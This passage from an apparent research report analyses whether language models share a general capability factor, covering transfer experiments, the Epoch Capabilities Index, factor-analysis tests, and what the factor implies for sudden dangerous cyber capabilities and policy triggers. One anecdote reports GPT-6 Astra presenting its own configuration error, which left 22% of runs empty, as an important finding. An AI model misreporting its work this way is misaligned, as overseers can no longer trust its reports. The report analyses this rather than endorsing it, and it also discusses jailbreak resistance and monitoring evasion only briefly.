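| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
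| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Gemma improved on four. On eight of the 14, one model improved while the other got worse, although some of these changes were under one point. If one ability determined performance on all these tasks and the training had simply raised it, scores would not have fallen on so many of them.

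To find out why, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 problems before and after training. In equal-sized samples of its answers, the average number of different strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the original model used three strategies across 16 attempts, while the trained model used the same one every time.

One proposal is that a model uses a set of strategies that many tasks share, and that training makes it use the ones that work on the training problems more often. Suppose a model uses strategies A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and mathematics training favours A and B equally. In the extreme case, the model stops using C and D, and the probability of A rises to 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. A task that needs A becomes easier, and one that needs C becomes impossible. This resembles sampling theory, except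 that strengthening some shared elements can weaken others.

The order of training matters too. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3% on science after training on science alone. Training it on mathematics afterwards lowered that score to 25.4%, roughly chance level. Training on mathematics first and then science gave a science score of 40.8%. Mutualism allows some abilities to compete, but in its standard form, final ability levels do not depend on how development began.

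These results are hard to reconcile with either of Epoch AI's worlds in its pure form. Skills do transfer, so developers do not have to train for every improvement separately, but some skills barely improve without training of their own. The experiments test only a short, late stage of training in fairly small models. Much of a model's general ability comes from the earlier stage, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. Testing the deep world properly would require training models from scratch with one subject removed from the text, then measuring how much worse their other skills are.

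### Does the factor in models have anything in common with human *g*?

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) claims that the general factor in language models does not resemble the one in humans. The paper presents this as a theorem, in which the models' general factor is a function of correlations in the training data, constraints of the model's design, sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and side effects of how the model splits text into pieces. Reddy concludes that this decomposition "shares no common factors with human g".

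Reddy does not prove the theorem, specify the function, estimate how much any of the four ingredients contributes, or compare them with the causes of human *g*. The paper also contains no factor analysis of models, and its tables report results for only eight models.

The test results in Reddy's paper do not support the claim, because the scoring appears to be faulty. On knowledge questions, every model got 100% when a program required an exact match with the expected answer, but only 25 to 62% when another language model judged the answers. An answer that matches exactly should also satisfy the judge, so the judge's scores should be at least as high. They should be higher in cases like Reddy's own example, where a long but correct answer about the capital of France fails the exact match and passes the judge. The printed instructions to the judge also assign a score of 1.0 to both correct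 and incorrect answers. Reddy's argument that eight perfect scores are practically impossible rests on a calculation that treats every answer as a coin toss, as if the models knew nothing.

The claim is reasonable if limited to physical causes, which must differ because language models have no dopamine receptors and people do not split text into pieces as models do. The two factors could still arise in similar ways. Children and language models must both read to solve an arithmetic word problem, so reading and arithmetic scores can correlate in both groups for the same reason. Even Reddy's first ingredient, correlations in the training data, has a human parallel, because children who get good teaching in one subject often get it in others.

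## Predicting new scores from one capability index

A general factor can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows what causes it. In tamarins, it helped to predict which of two monkeys would do better on a task. With language models, researchers can estimate the actual scores by summarising each model's results in a single number, called a capability index. This works well when the models range from weak to strong, but it helps little in choosing between models with similar index values.

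### One scale for models and benchmarks

Two models are easy to compare only if they have taken the same benchmarks, and models released years apart rarely have. Early models would score near zero on recent benchmarks, and recent models get almost everything right on early ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by putting models and benchmarks on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which uses one equation throughout:

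expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep when all the questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets the model answer many more of them.

Taking the logit of both sides gives

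logit(expected score) = *αC* − *αD*

which has the form of the common-factor model, with capability as the factor and the slope as the loading. Unlike an ordinary factor analysis, which discards each test's average when it standardises the scores, this method estimates how hard each benchmark is. It also needs no imputation, because each score a model has received adds one equation and missing scores add none.

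Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They included only models with at least four scores. A program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. The fit did not use release dates or training compute. The predictions would stay the same if the researchers added the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if they stretched the whole scale and flattened the slopes to match. They therefore fixed WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

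On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The equation predicts that GPT-4 will score 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 will score 93%. On a made-up harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it predicts 3% for GPT-4 and 65% for GPT-5.

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose a new model has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 80%. The logit of 0.8 is 1.39, so

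*C* = 2.5 + 1.39 / 4 = 2.85

and the model should score about 95% on WinoGrande. In practice a single odd result matters less than it does here, because every model in the index has several scores.

### How accurate the predictions are

Ho and colleagues cross-validated the method by repeatedly fitting the equation to nine-tenths of the scores and predicting the rest. It explained 86% of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Some of that 86% requires no knowledge of the model, because low scores are predictable on a hard benchmark. Within single benchmarks, the equation explained an average of 71% of the variance for those with scores from more than 25 models, and 81% for those with more than 40. These two figures somewhat overstate how well the equation predicts new scores, because they were calculated on scores used to fit it.

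A better test is to predict something outside the index. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon in about 60% of the models that had both, and then predicted the rest. The line explained 85% of the variance:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

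This gives time horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Of the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median explained 62%, so an index that combines many benchmarks predicts better than a typical benchmark. However, capability and time horizons have both risen steadily over the years, so part of the 85% only reflects newer models being better at both.

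The equation would give every model a capability score even if one number were a poor summary, but its prediction errors can show what that number misses. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a geography test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This pattern fits the second component in Epoch AI's separate analysis.

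When a benchmark is so new that nearly every model scores close to zero, researchers cannot tell from the data how much more capability a model would need to reach 50%. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, its predictions of future models' scores will be too low.

The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight, even with the same models. The trend over time depends less on the selection. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

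### Current values and trend

Epoch AI scaled the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't 15% more capable than one that scores 130. Epoch AI now calculates the index from 41 benchmarks.

In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record index score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lee had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score may have risen from 166 to 169 because new scores change the estimates for models already in the index. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2.

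The best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, according to an Epoch AI data insight. In 2025, Ho and colleagues found a rise of 0.55 units a year, which converts to roughly 13 to 16 points, so the trend they found has continued. At 14 points a year, a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the same rate would have raised the best score to about 168 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 is some way above the trend.

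The evidence for an earlier acceleration is weaker. Ho and colleagues found that progress was faster after the spring of 2024, at 0.69 units a year compared with 0.35 before. But their detection method also found an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

### Observational scaling laws

An earlier method predicts scores from several dimensions instead of one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced it in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They first reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few principal components. Within a family of models trained in the same way, each component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

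component = *a* × log(compute) + *b*

Each family has its own *a* and *b*, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. A logistic curve, shared by all the families, relates the components to scores on a new task. Researchers can therefore use existing models to estimate how performance on the task will change with compute, instead of training a series of models of increasing size, which is expensive.

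*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* later tested this approach on 19 held-out tasks. Principal components predicted scores much more accurately than model size alone did, but Kearns's own factors were better still. Kearns explains that principal components treat noise in the benchmarks as capability, so they overfit the observed benchmarks and generalize less well to new ones.

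### A test with thresholds fixed in advance

Zhu examined whether benchmarks meant to resemble paid work measure anything that other benchmarks miss. Four of the twelve benchmarks were "economic" in this sense. In GDPval, judges compare work products from various professions. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, models carry out tasks by typing computer commands. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, they use software tools to help customers. The other eight covered science, programming, long documents and following instructions.

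The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu kept benchmarks with scores for at least 60 configurations, and configurations with scores on at least eight benchmarks, which left 421 configurations. The main results use only the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu saved a plan with numerical thresholds 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard, which was already public.

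| Prediction in the plan | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5%: met |
| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and more than of any other factor | 50.5%: met |
| Date adjustment reduces its share | By at least 15 percentage points | 14.9 points: not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor after date adjustment | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load at 0.40 or more, and higher than on any other | Only one factor kept: not met |
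| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The gain is clearly above zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Clear gain, three of four improve: met |

The narrow failure on date adjustment means little, because the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points and Zhu chose the 15-point threshold after misreading a result in Kearns's thesis. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, which left 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points.

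The 74.5% is also unstable and probably too low. It comes from an analysis in which Zhu extracted three factors, with squared loadings that add up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. But the second principal component of the same scores has a variance of only 0.91, so no second dimension could account for 2.34. The method must have assigned some of the general factor's variance to the second factor. If neither smaller dimension can exceed 0.91, the largest must account for at least about 83% of the common variance. Zhu's alternative analyses, such as using ranks instead of scores, gave 90 to 95%.

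### Predicting the economic benchmarks

To test prediction, Zhu removed one economic benchmark and divided the 96 configurations into five groups. Using four of the groups, Zhu calculated an average score and a set of factors from the other eleven benchmarks and learned how these related to the missing benchmark. Zhu then predicted the missing benchmark's scores in the fifth group. Zhu repeated this for every group and all four economic benchmarks, with the following results.

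| Information used to predict the missing score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| First of three factors | 11% |
| All three factors | 81% |
| All three factors, plus date, size and similar details | 80% |

A plain average predicts new scores well, explaining 77% of the variance. If scores are roughly normally distributed, that means it picks the better of two random models about 84% of the time. This is far above the 64.5% for tamarins and close to the 85% that Deaner and colleagues reported for rankings between groups of primates. Models again look more like different species than like members of one species.

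The three factors reduced the unexplained variance from 23% to 19%. This reduction is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points). It was almost the same among the 89 distinct models and larger when Zhu used four or five factors.

Some of this accuracy comes from similar benchmarks that remained in the data. When Zhu removed one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in, and so did Terminal-Bench Hard, a close relative of Terminal-Bench v2.1. Removing all the work-like benchmarks together would have been a harder test. The method also needs scores on the missing benchmark for about 77 configurations before it can predict the rest, so it would not work for a benchmark with no scores yet.

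### Why one factor and several factors can both be right

Parallel analysis kept only one factor, but three factors predicted scores better than a single index. Both results can hold because prediction can improve with far less additional variance than parallel analysis requires to keep a second factor. That factor's variance would have had to exceed 1.57, more than the total variance of one and a half benchmarks. Compared with the single index, the three factors explained an extra 3.7% of the variance on average for the economic benchmarks and 4.8% for the other eight. Summed over all twelve benchmarks, these gains come to about 0.5 on the same scale, a third of what parallel analysis would require.

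The gain on the other eight benchmarks also shows that the extra information isn't specific to paid work. The four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on Zhu's factor for tool use and work-like tasks, at 0.50 to 1.01. But two benchmarks that Zhu had not classed as economic also loaded on it, Terminal-Bench Hard at 0.82 and a general knowledge test at 0.69. The twelve benchmarks therefore seem to measure one large dimension and some smaller ones, none of which is unique to the economic benchmarks.

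### Why the first factor alone predicts badly

The first factor explains only 11% of the variance, while a plain average explains 77%. Zhu does not explain this gap, but the method used to calculate factor scores can account for it. Zhu's rotation allowed the three factors to correlate, and two of the three pairs still correlated at about 0.7 after date adjustment. But for the predictions, Zhu calculated factor scores with a formula that is correct only when factors are uncorrelated. When factors correlate, the formula gives the part of each factor that the others cannot predict, which leaves out most of the general ability they share.

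A simplified case with two factors, *F*₁ and *F*₂, shows how much this matters. Suppose they correlate at 0.7 and a benchmark depends equally on both. *F*₁ by itself would explain 85% of the variance in the benchmark. The formula instead produces a score proportional to

*F*₁ − 0.7*F*₂

which explains only 15%. A model that is strong on both factors, at +2 and +2, gets 0.6. A specialist at +1 and −1 gets 1.7, although it is worse on both. Nothing is lost when a regression has both scores, because it can add them together and recover the general ability. The 11% is therefore a poor guide to how well a general factor predicts, and the 77% from the plain average is a much better one.

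The same scores probably explain why the advantage of using several factors depends on the prediction method. The results for the average and for all three factors come from ridge regression, which predicts scores from a weighted sum of the inputs and penalizes large weights. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by yes-or-no rules and predict an average for each group. With these methods, the single index explained roughly 72 to 76% of the variance, while the three factors explained a little over half.

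A tree can split models by their average score with one rule, such as "above 0.5". With three factor scores, general ability is a sum, but each rule can use only one score. The tree needs many rules to approximate the sum, and with only about 77 configurations to learn from, each group soon becomes very small. The reversal is therefore more likely to reflect a small sample and inputs that suit trees poorly than a lack of smaller dimensions. Ridge regression was also the most accurate method for both the index and the three factors. But Zhu's plan did not say which method would decide the result, so the success of its last prediction depends partly on a choice made later.

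### Two models with the same index

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have almost the same index value but scored very differently on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on these tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, or 17 points below Fable 5.2, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on an earlier round, explains the scoring. Each task has a list of requirements, and a model's score is the percentage of them that its work meets. Staff could hand over a task only if the model scored 100%, and work that scored 65% would go back for revision. In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, as one might have expected from their similar index values.

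Many of the failures in the earlier round were errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Few standard benchmarks would detect such a mistake, because they mostly use tasks that are easy to grade.

A 17-point gap is not unusual given the index's precision. If the typical prediction error is 10 points and the errors for two models are independent, the typical error in the difference between their scores is √2 × 10, or about 14 points. Two models with equal index values would then differ by at least 17 points on over a fifth of benchmarks.

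The high figures for variance explained come from samples with a wide range of models, and they fall when the range is narrower. The average of eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variance among Zhu's 96 configurations. If the spread in that average were half as wide and the prediction errors stayed the same size, it would explain about 46%. It would explain none of the difference between two models with the same average. Someone choosing between the leading models would therefore do better to test them on the task in question.

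*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models on 206 work tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite doing badly at software engineering. We therefore should not conclude that Fable 5.2 has more of some general ability to do real work that the index misses.

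## What a general factor implies for sudden dangerous capabilities

Governments and AI developers want to know in advance when models will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. A capability index predicts many skills well, but a dangerous skill could still appear with little warning in three ways. In an index leap, a new model is far better than its predecessors at almost everything. In a skill leap, a model becomes much better at one kind of task than its index would predict. In a threshold crossing, the index and the underlying skills rise steadily, but success at a demanding task goes from rare to common within months.

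A strong general factor is evidence only against leaps in individual skills, because it means that models' scores are rarely far from what their general level predicts. It describes how models differ from one another and doesn't limit how fast the best ones improve.

The best score on a general capability index can jump with a single release. In June 2024, the best model scored 130.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and models without special training in reasoning were improving by about 6 points a year. That September, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6, according to data from Epoch AI. The gain was equal to about a year of progress at the earlier rate. Its successor o1 added another 6 points in December, but from then until June 2026 no new record beat the previous one by much more than 3 points. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up since 2024 may be less general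 than it looks. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, and the available benchmarks lean towards mathematics and programming.

### Steady progress across a steep threshold

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the attack with probability *p*²⁰. The table gives the chance of completing attacks of different lengths.

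| Success on each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

If a model's success rate on each step of a 20-step attack rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of finishing the attack rises from 1% to 36%. A further rise to 99% per step brings that chance to 82%. The three per-step rates are almost evenly spaced on the logit scale, at 1.4, 2.9 and 4.6. If the slope for a single step is 4 and capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues found, each of the two improvements takes about nine months. A count of finished attacks would therefore stay near zero for years and then rise sharply.

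The threshold is less sharp if a model can correct its mistakes or an attacker can repeat the whole attack. A model that gets 95% of steps right, notices half its mistakes and retries those steps once will finish 59% of attacks instead of 36%. Repeating the attack can make a model dangerous well before any single attempt is likely to work. At 80% per step, 100 independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of producing at least one success, provided that the failures did not alert anyone.

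Researchers have argued over a similar effect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. One example was three-digit addition. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. A rule that requires an exact match gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size.

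Later work supported parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models do no better than chance until they predict text well enough, even with smooth scoring. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow S-shaped curves that researchers can estimate from weaker models. For a dangerous task, all-or-nothing scoring often reflects the potential harm better, since a thief who completes 19 of 20 steps may gain nothing. Partial credit is better for forecasting because it shows how close models are to completing the task.

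Any forecast that relies on an index of general capability needs data linking that index to the task being forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested two-step methods for predicting how well models will do as agents. These methods first predict a general measure, such as the first principal component, and then use it to predict agent performance. If no model has completed a task and nobody has recorded partial progress on it, there are no data for the second step.

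### What the cause of the factor implies

The jumps we should expect also depend on what produces the general capability factor. If one underlying ability drives every skill, hazardous skills will develop with general progress even if nobody trains for them. Rises in the index would then warn of hazardous skills, but developers could hardly keep those skills out of a capable model, because whatever makes a model better at repairing software would also make it better at attacking it.

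If developers build skills separately, they can more easily leave out the dangerous ones. But someone could then train a middling model intensively on hacking, and its low score on a general capability index would falsely reassure people.

The training experiments with small models support a mixture of the two. Almost any training helped with mathematics, while logic mostly needed training on logic itself. Hacking is probably more like mathematics, since it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

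Hazardous knowledge follows general capability closely. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave 26 chat models a general capability score, based on the first principal component of twelve benchmarks. They compared it with accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of knowledge that could help someone attack computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. The rank correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (Ren and colleagues print them as negative numbers because they count lower accuracy as safer.)

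An ordinary capability benchmark would give about the same result. The first component accounted for 70.8% of total variance, so a typical benchmark in the set has a loading of about 0.84, the square root of 0.708. The models' hazardous knowledge therefore kept pace with their other abilities. However, the models ranged from 0.5 billion to more than 140 billion parameters, and such a wide range strengthens every correlation. Knowing hazardous facts also doesn't make a model able to carry out an attack.

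More capable models did not resist misuse any better. Ren and colleagues tried three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The correlations between resistance and general capability ranged from −0.28 to −0.43, although with 26 models only the strongest is distinguishable from zero.

Developers may be able to remove hazardous knowledge without reducing general capability, even if the two are highly correlated across models. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without harming their unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Among ordinary models, hazardous knowledge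 probably rises with general capability because developers train them on similar text, and better models learn more from all of it.

Omitting hacking would be harder, because it would probably mean giving up much of a model's programming ability. Anthropic chose to block it instead. According to their system card (the safety and capability report published with a release), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards against high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

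### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, is the best-documented possible example of a jump in a dangerous skill. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Most of them test exploitation, which means using a known flaw, for instance to run the attacker's code on someone else's computer. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

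An earlier analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, estimated that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead in cybersecurity and level with GPT-5.5. Its strongest evidence was that both models scored a little over 80% on the CyberGym benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that such scores are close to the highest possible, in which case CyberGym could not show a large gap. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer benchmarks on which models can still score much higher, do show one, so the seven-month estimate is more credible.

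The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026) reports that it reached about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were also searching much harder. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

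Whether the model's general index also jumped depends on what it is compared with. *How good is Mythos?* used Anthropic's published benchmark results to estimate the model's score on Epoch AI's index at 160.4 or 161.5, depending on which benchmarks were included. These scores are one to two months ahead of the trend for all developers, with uncertainty ranges that run from one month behind to 4.5 months ahead.

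Anthropic reported a bigger jump in the system card for Mythos Preview. It used its own version of the index, which includes hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and compared the model only with earlier Claude models. Progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model marks the start of the faster period. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, says the index rose by about 15 points a year before the break in all three versions of the calculation, and by 29, 30 or 67 afterwards. The 67 comes from starting the faster period at Claude Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, so it depends almost entirely on two models. Few benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, which adds to the uncertainty.

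*How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. A large jump for one company can be a small one for the industry if that company was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Size may also have contributed. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was almost exactly on the old Claude trend, and *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its greater size.

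Epoch AI measured cybersecurity against all developers' models, so the comparable figure for general capability is a lead of one to two months. On the best estimates, exploitation was therefore about five months further ahead than general capability, which makes it a skill leap. But the intervals overlap, so the two could have moved together. GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its general score of 158.7 was roughly on trend, while its hacking was about three months ahead.

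Exploiting software vulnerabilities takes long stretches of programming work, and Claude models were already better at agentic tasks than their general capability would predict. A leap in hacking skill therefore does not show that Anthropic trained the model to hack. A forecaster who used Epoch AI's second component as well as its index might have expected part of the model's lead.

Mythos Preview also crossed a threshold. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on single challenges but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Small gains in reliability would produce this pattern. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulation that would take an expert more than ten hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 later succeeded in two of ten. Opus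 4.6 had never finished, but it completed 28 steps in its best attempt.

If every step were equally hard, a reliability of about 96% per step would produce Mythos Preview's 30% success rate. A model with 90% reliability per step would finish only 3% of the time, but in ten attempts it would have about a 40% chance of completing at least 28 steps at least once. A rise from 90% to 96% is enough to explain the difference between a model that never finishes and one that sometimes does. Real attacks would be harder, because the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

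This effect probably does not explain the seven-month lead on the cybersecurity index, which already allows for how steep each benchmark is.

### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Some researchers expect index leaps in AI because of a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are only three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet humans have been to the Moon. This difference evolved in only a few million years. If AI is similar, a modest improvement in a model's design or size could make it vastly more capable at almost everything.

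Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training methods behind modern chatbots, replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution had never selected for it, so a small change could bring a huge gain. He argued that AI developers constantly select for useful abilities, so they would find and exploit each small improvement early. He therefore expected progress to be very fast but continuous, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubled in one.

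Evidence from primates supports part of each argument. Species with larger brains score higher on *G*, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. But in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on physical problems, and the children were clearly better only on social ones, such as learning from a demonstration. Much of the gap between adult humans and chimpanzees may therefore come from what people learn from one another.

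Small differences in social learning can have very large effects. Suppose each generation discovers *n* new skills and inherits a fraction *r* of what the previous one knew. The number of skills then settles at

skills = *n* / (1 − *r*)

which is 10*n* if *r* is 0.90 and 100*n* if *r* is 0.99. A species that learns slightly more faithfully ends up with ten times as many skills. On this account, the gap is a threshold crossing, in which individual ability rose modestly and its accumulated results rose enormously.

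Language models already learn from the accumulated text of human culture, so they cannot gain the same advantage a second time. They could reach other thresholds of this kind, most obviously in AI research, where better models may help build even better ones.

Events since 2018 have not settled the dispute. While debating it, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two. The capability index fits Christiano's view better. Even the leap to reasoning models added only about as much as a year of earlier progress, and the highest score then rose almost linearly until mid-2026. We can't infer much from either result about models that do most AI research themselves.

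### A general index as a policy trigger

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits on capability. Each developer would wait at a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to continue. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but described three drawbacks of using loss.

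A limit on loss would miss everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. Claude models before Mythos Preview took a year to improve by that much. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score, 137 compared with 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

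Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond. They could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan suggests also tracking the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

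An index of finished models would detect gains from reinforcement learning, but developers could manipulate that too, for example through their choice of benchmarks. It is also an imprecise guide to any single dangerous capability. Mythos Preview's extra five months of progress in exploitation equal about 6 index points, at 14 points a year. If developers expected dangerous hacking at a certain index value, they would have to set a trigger at least 6 points lower to catch a similar jump in skill, and about 13 points lower to allow for the upper end of Epoch AI's interval. Such an early trigger would be a small burden if it only required security tests, but a very large one if it halted development.

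Anthropic already uses its index to check whether AI-assisted research has doubled the pace of AI progress, a threshold in its safety policy. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reasons that if the index has not accelerated, AI is almost certainly not causing an acceleration. This inference can fail if new ideas are getting harder to find, because AI could then double the pace that people would have managed alone while the index keeps rising at its old rate.

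The index accelerated with Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved to determine why, and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. It gave outside reviewers more detail but withheld the evidence from the public. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the decision reflected what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. Waiting for the index to confirm an acceleration would have meant acting later.

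General capability also serves as a shortcut in risk assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts its assessment from the finding that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as posing very low alignment risk. This comparison is reasonable for risks that require broad ability, but it would be a poor substitute for testing hacking directly. Anthropic runs separate cybersecurity tests, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8.

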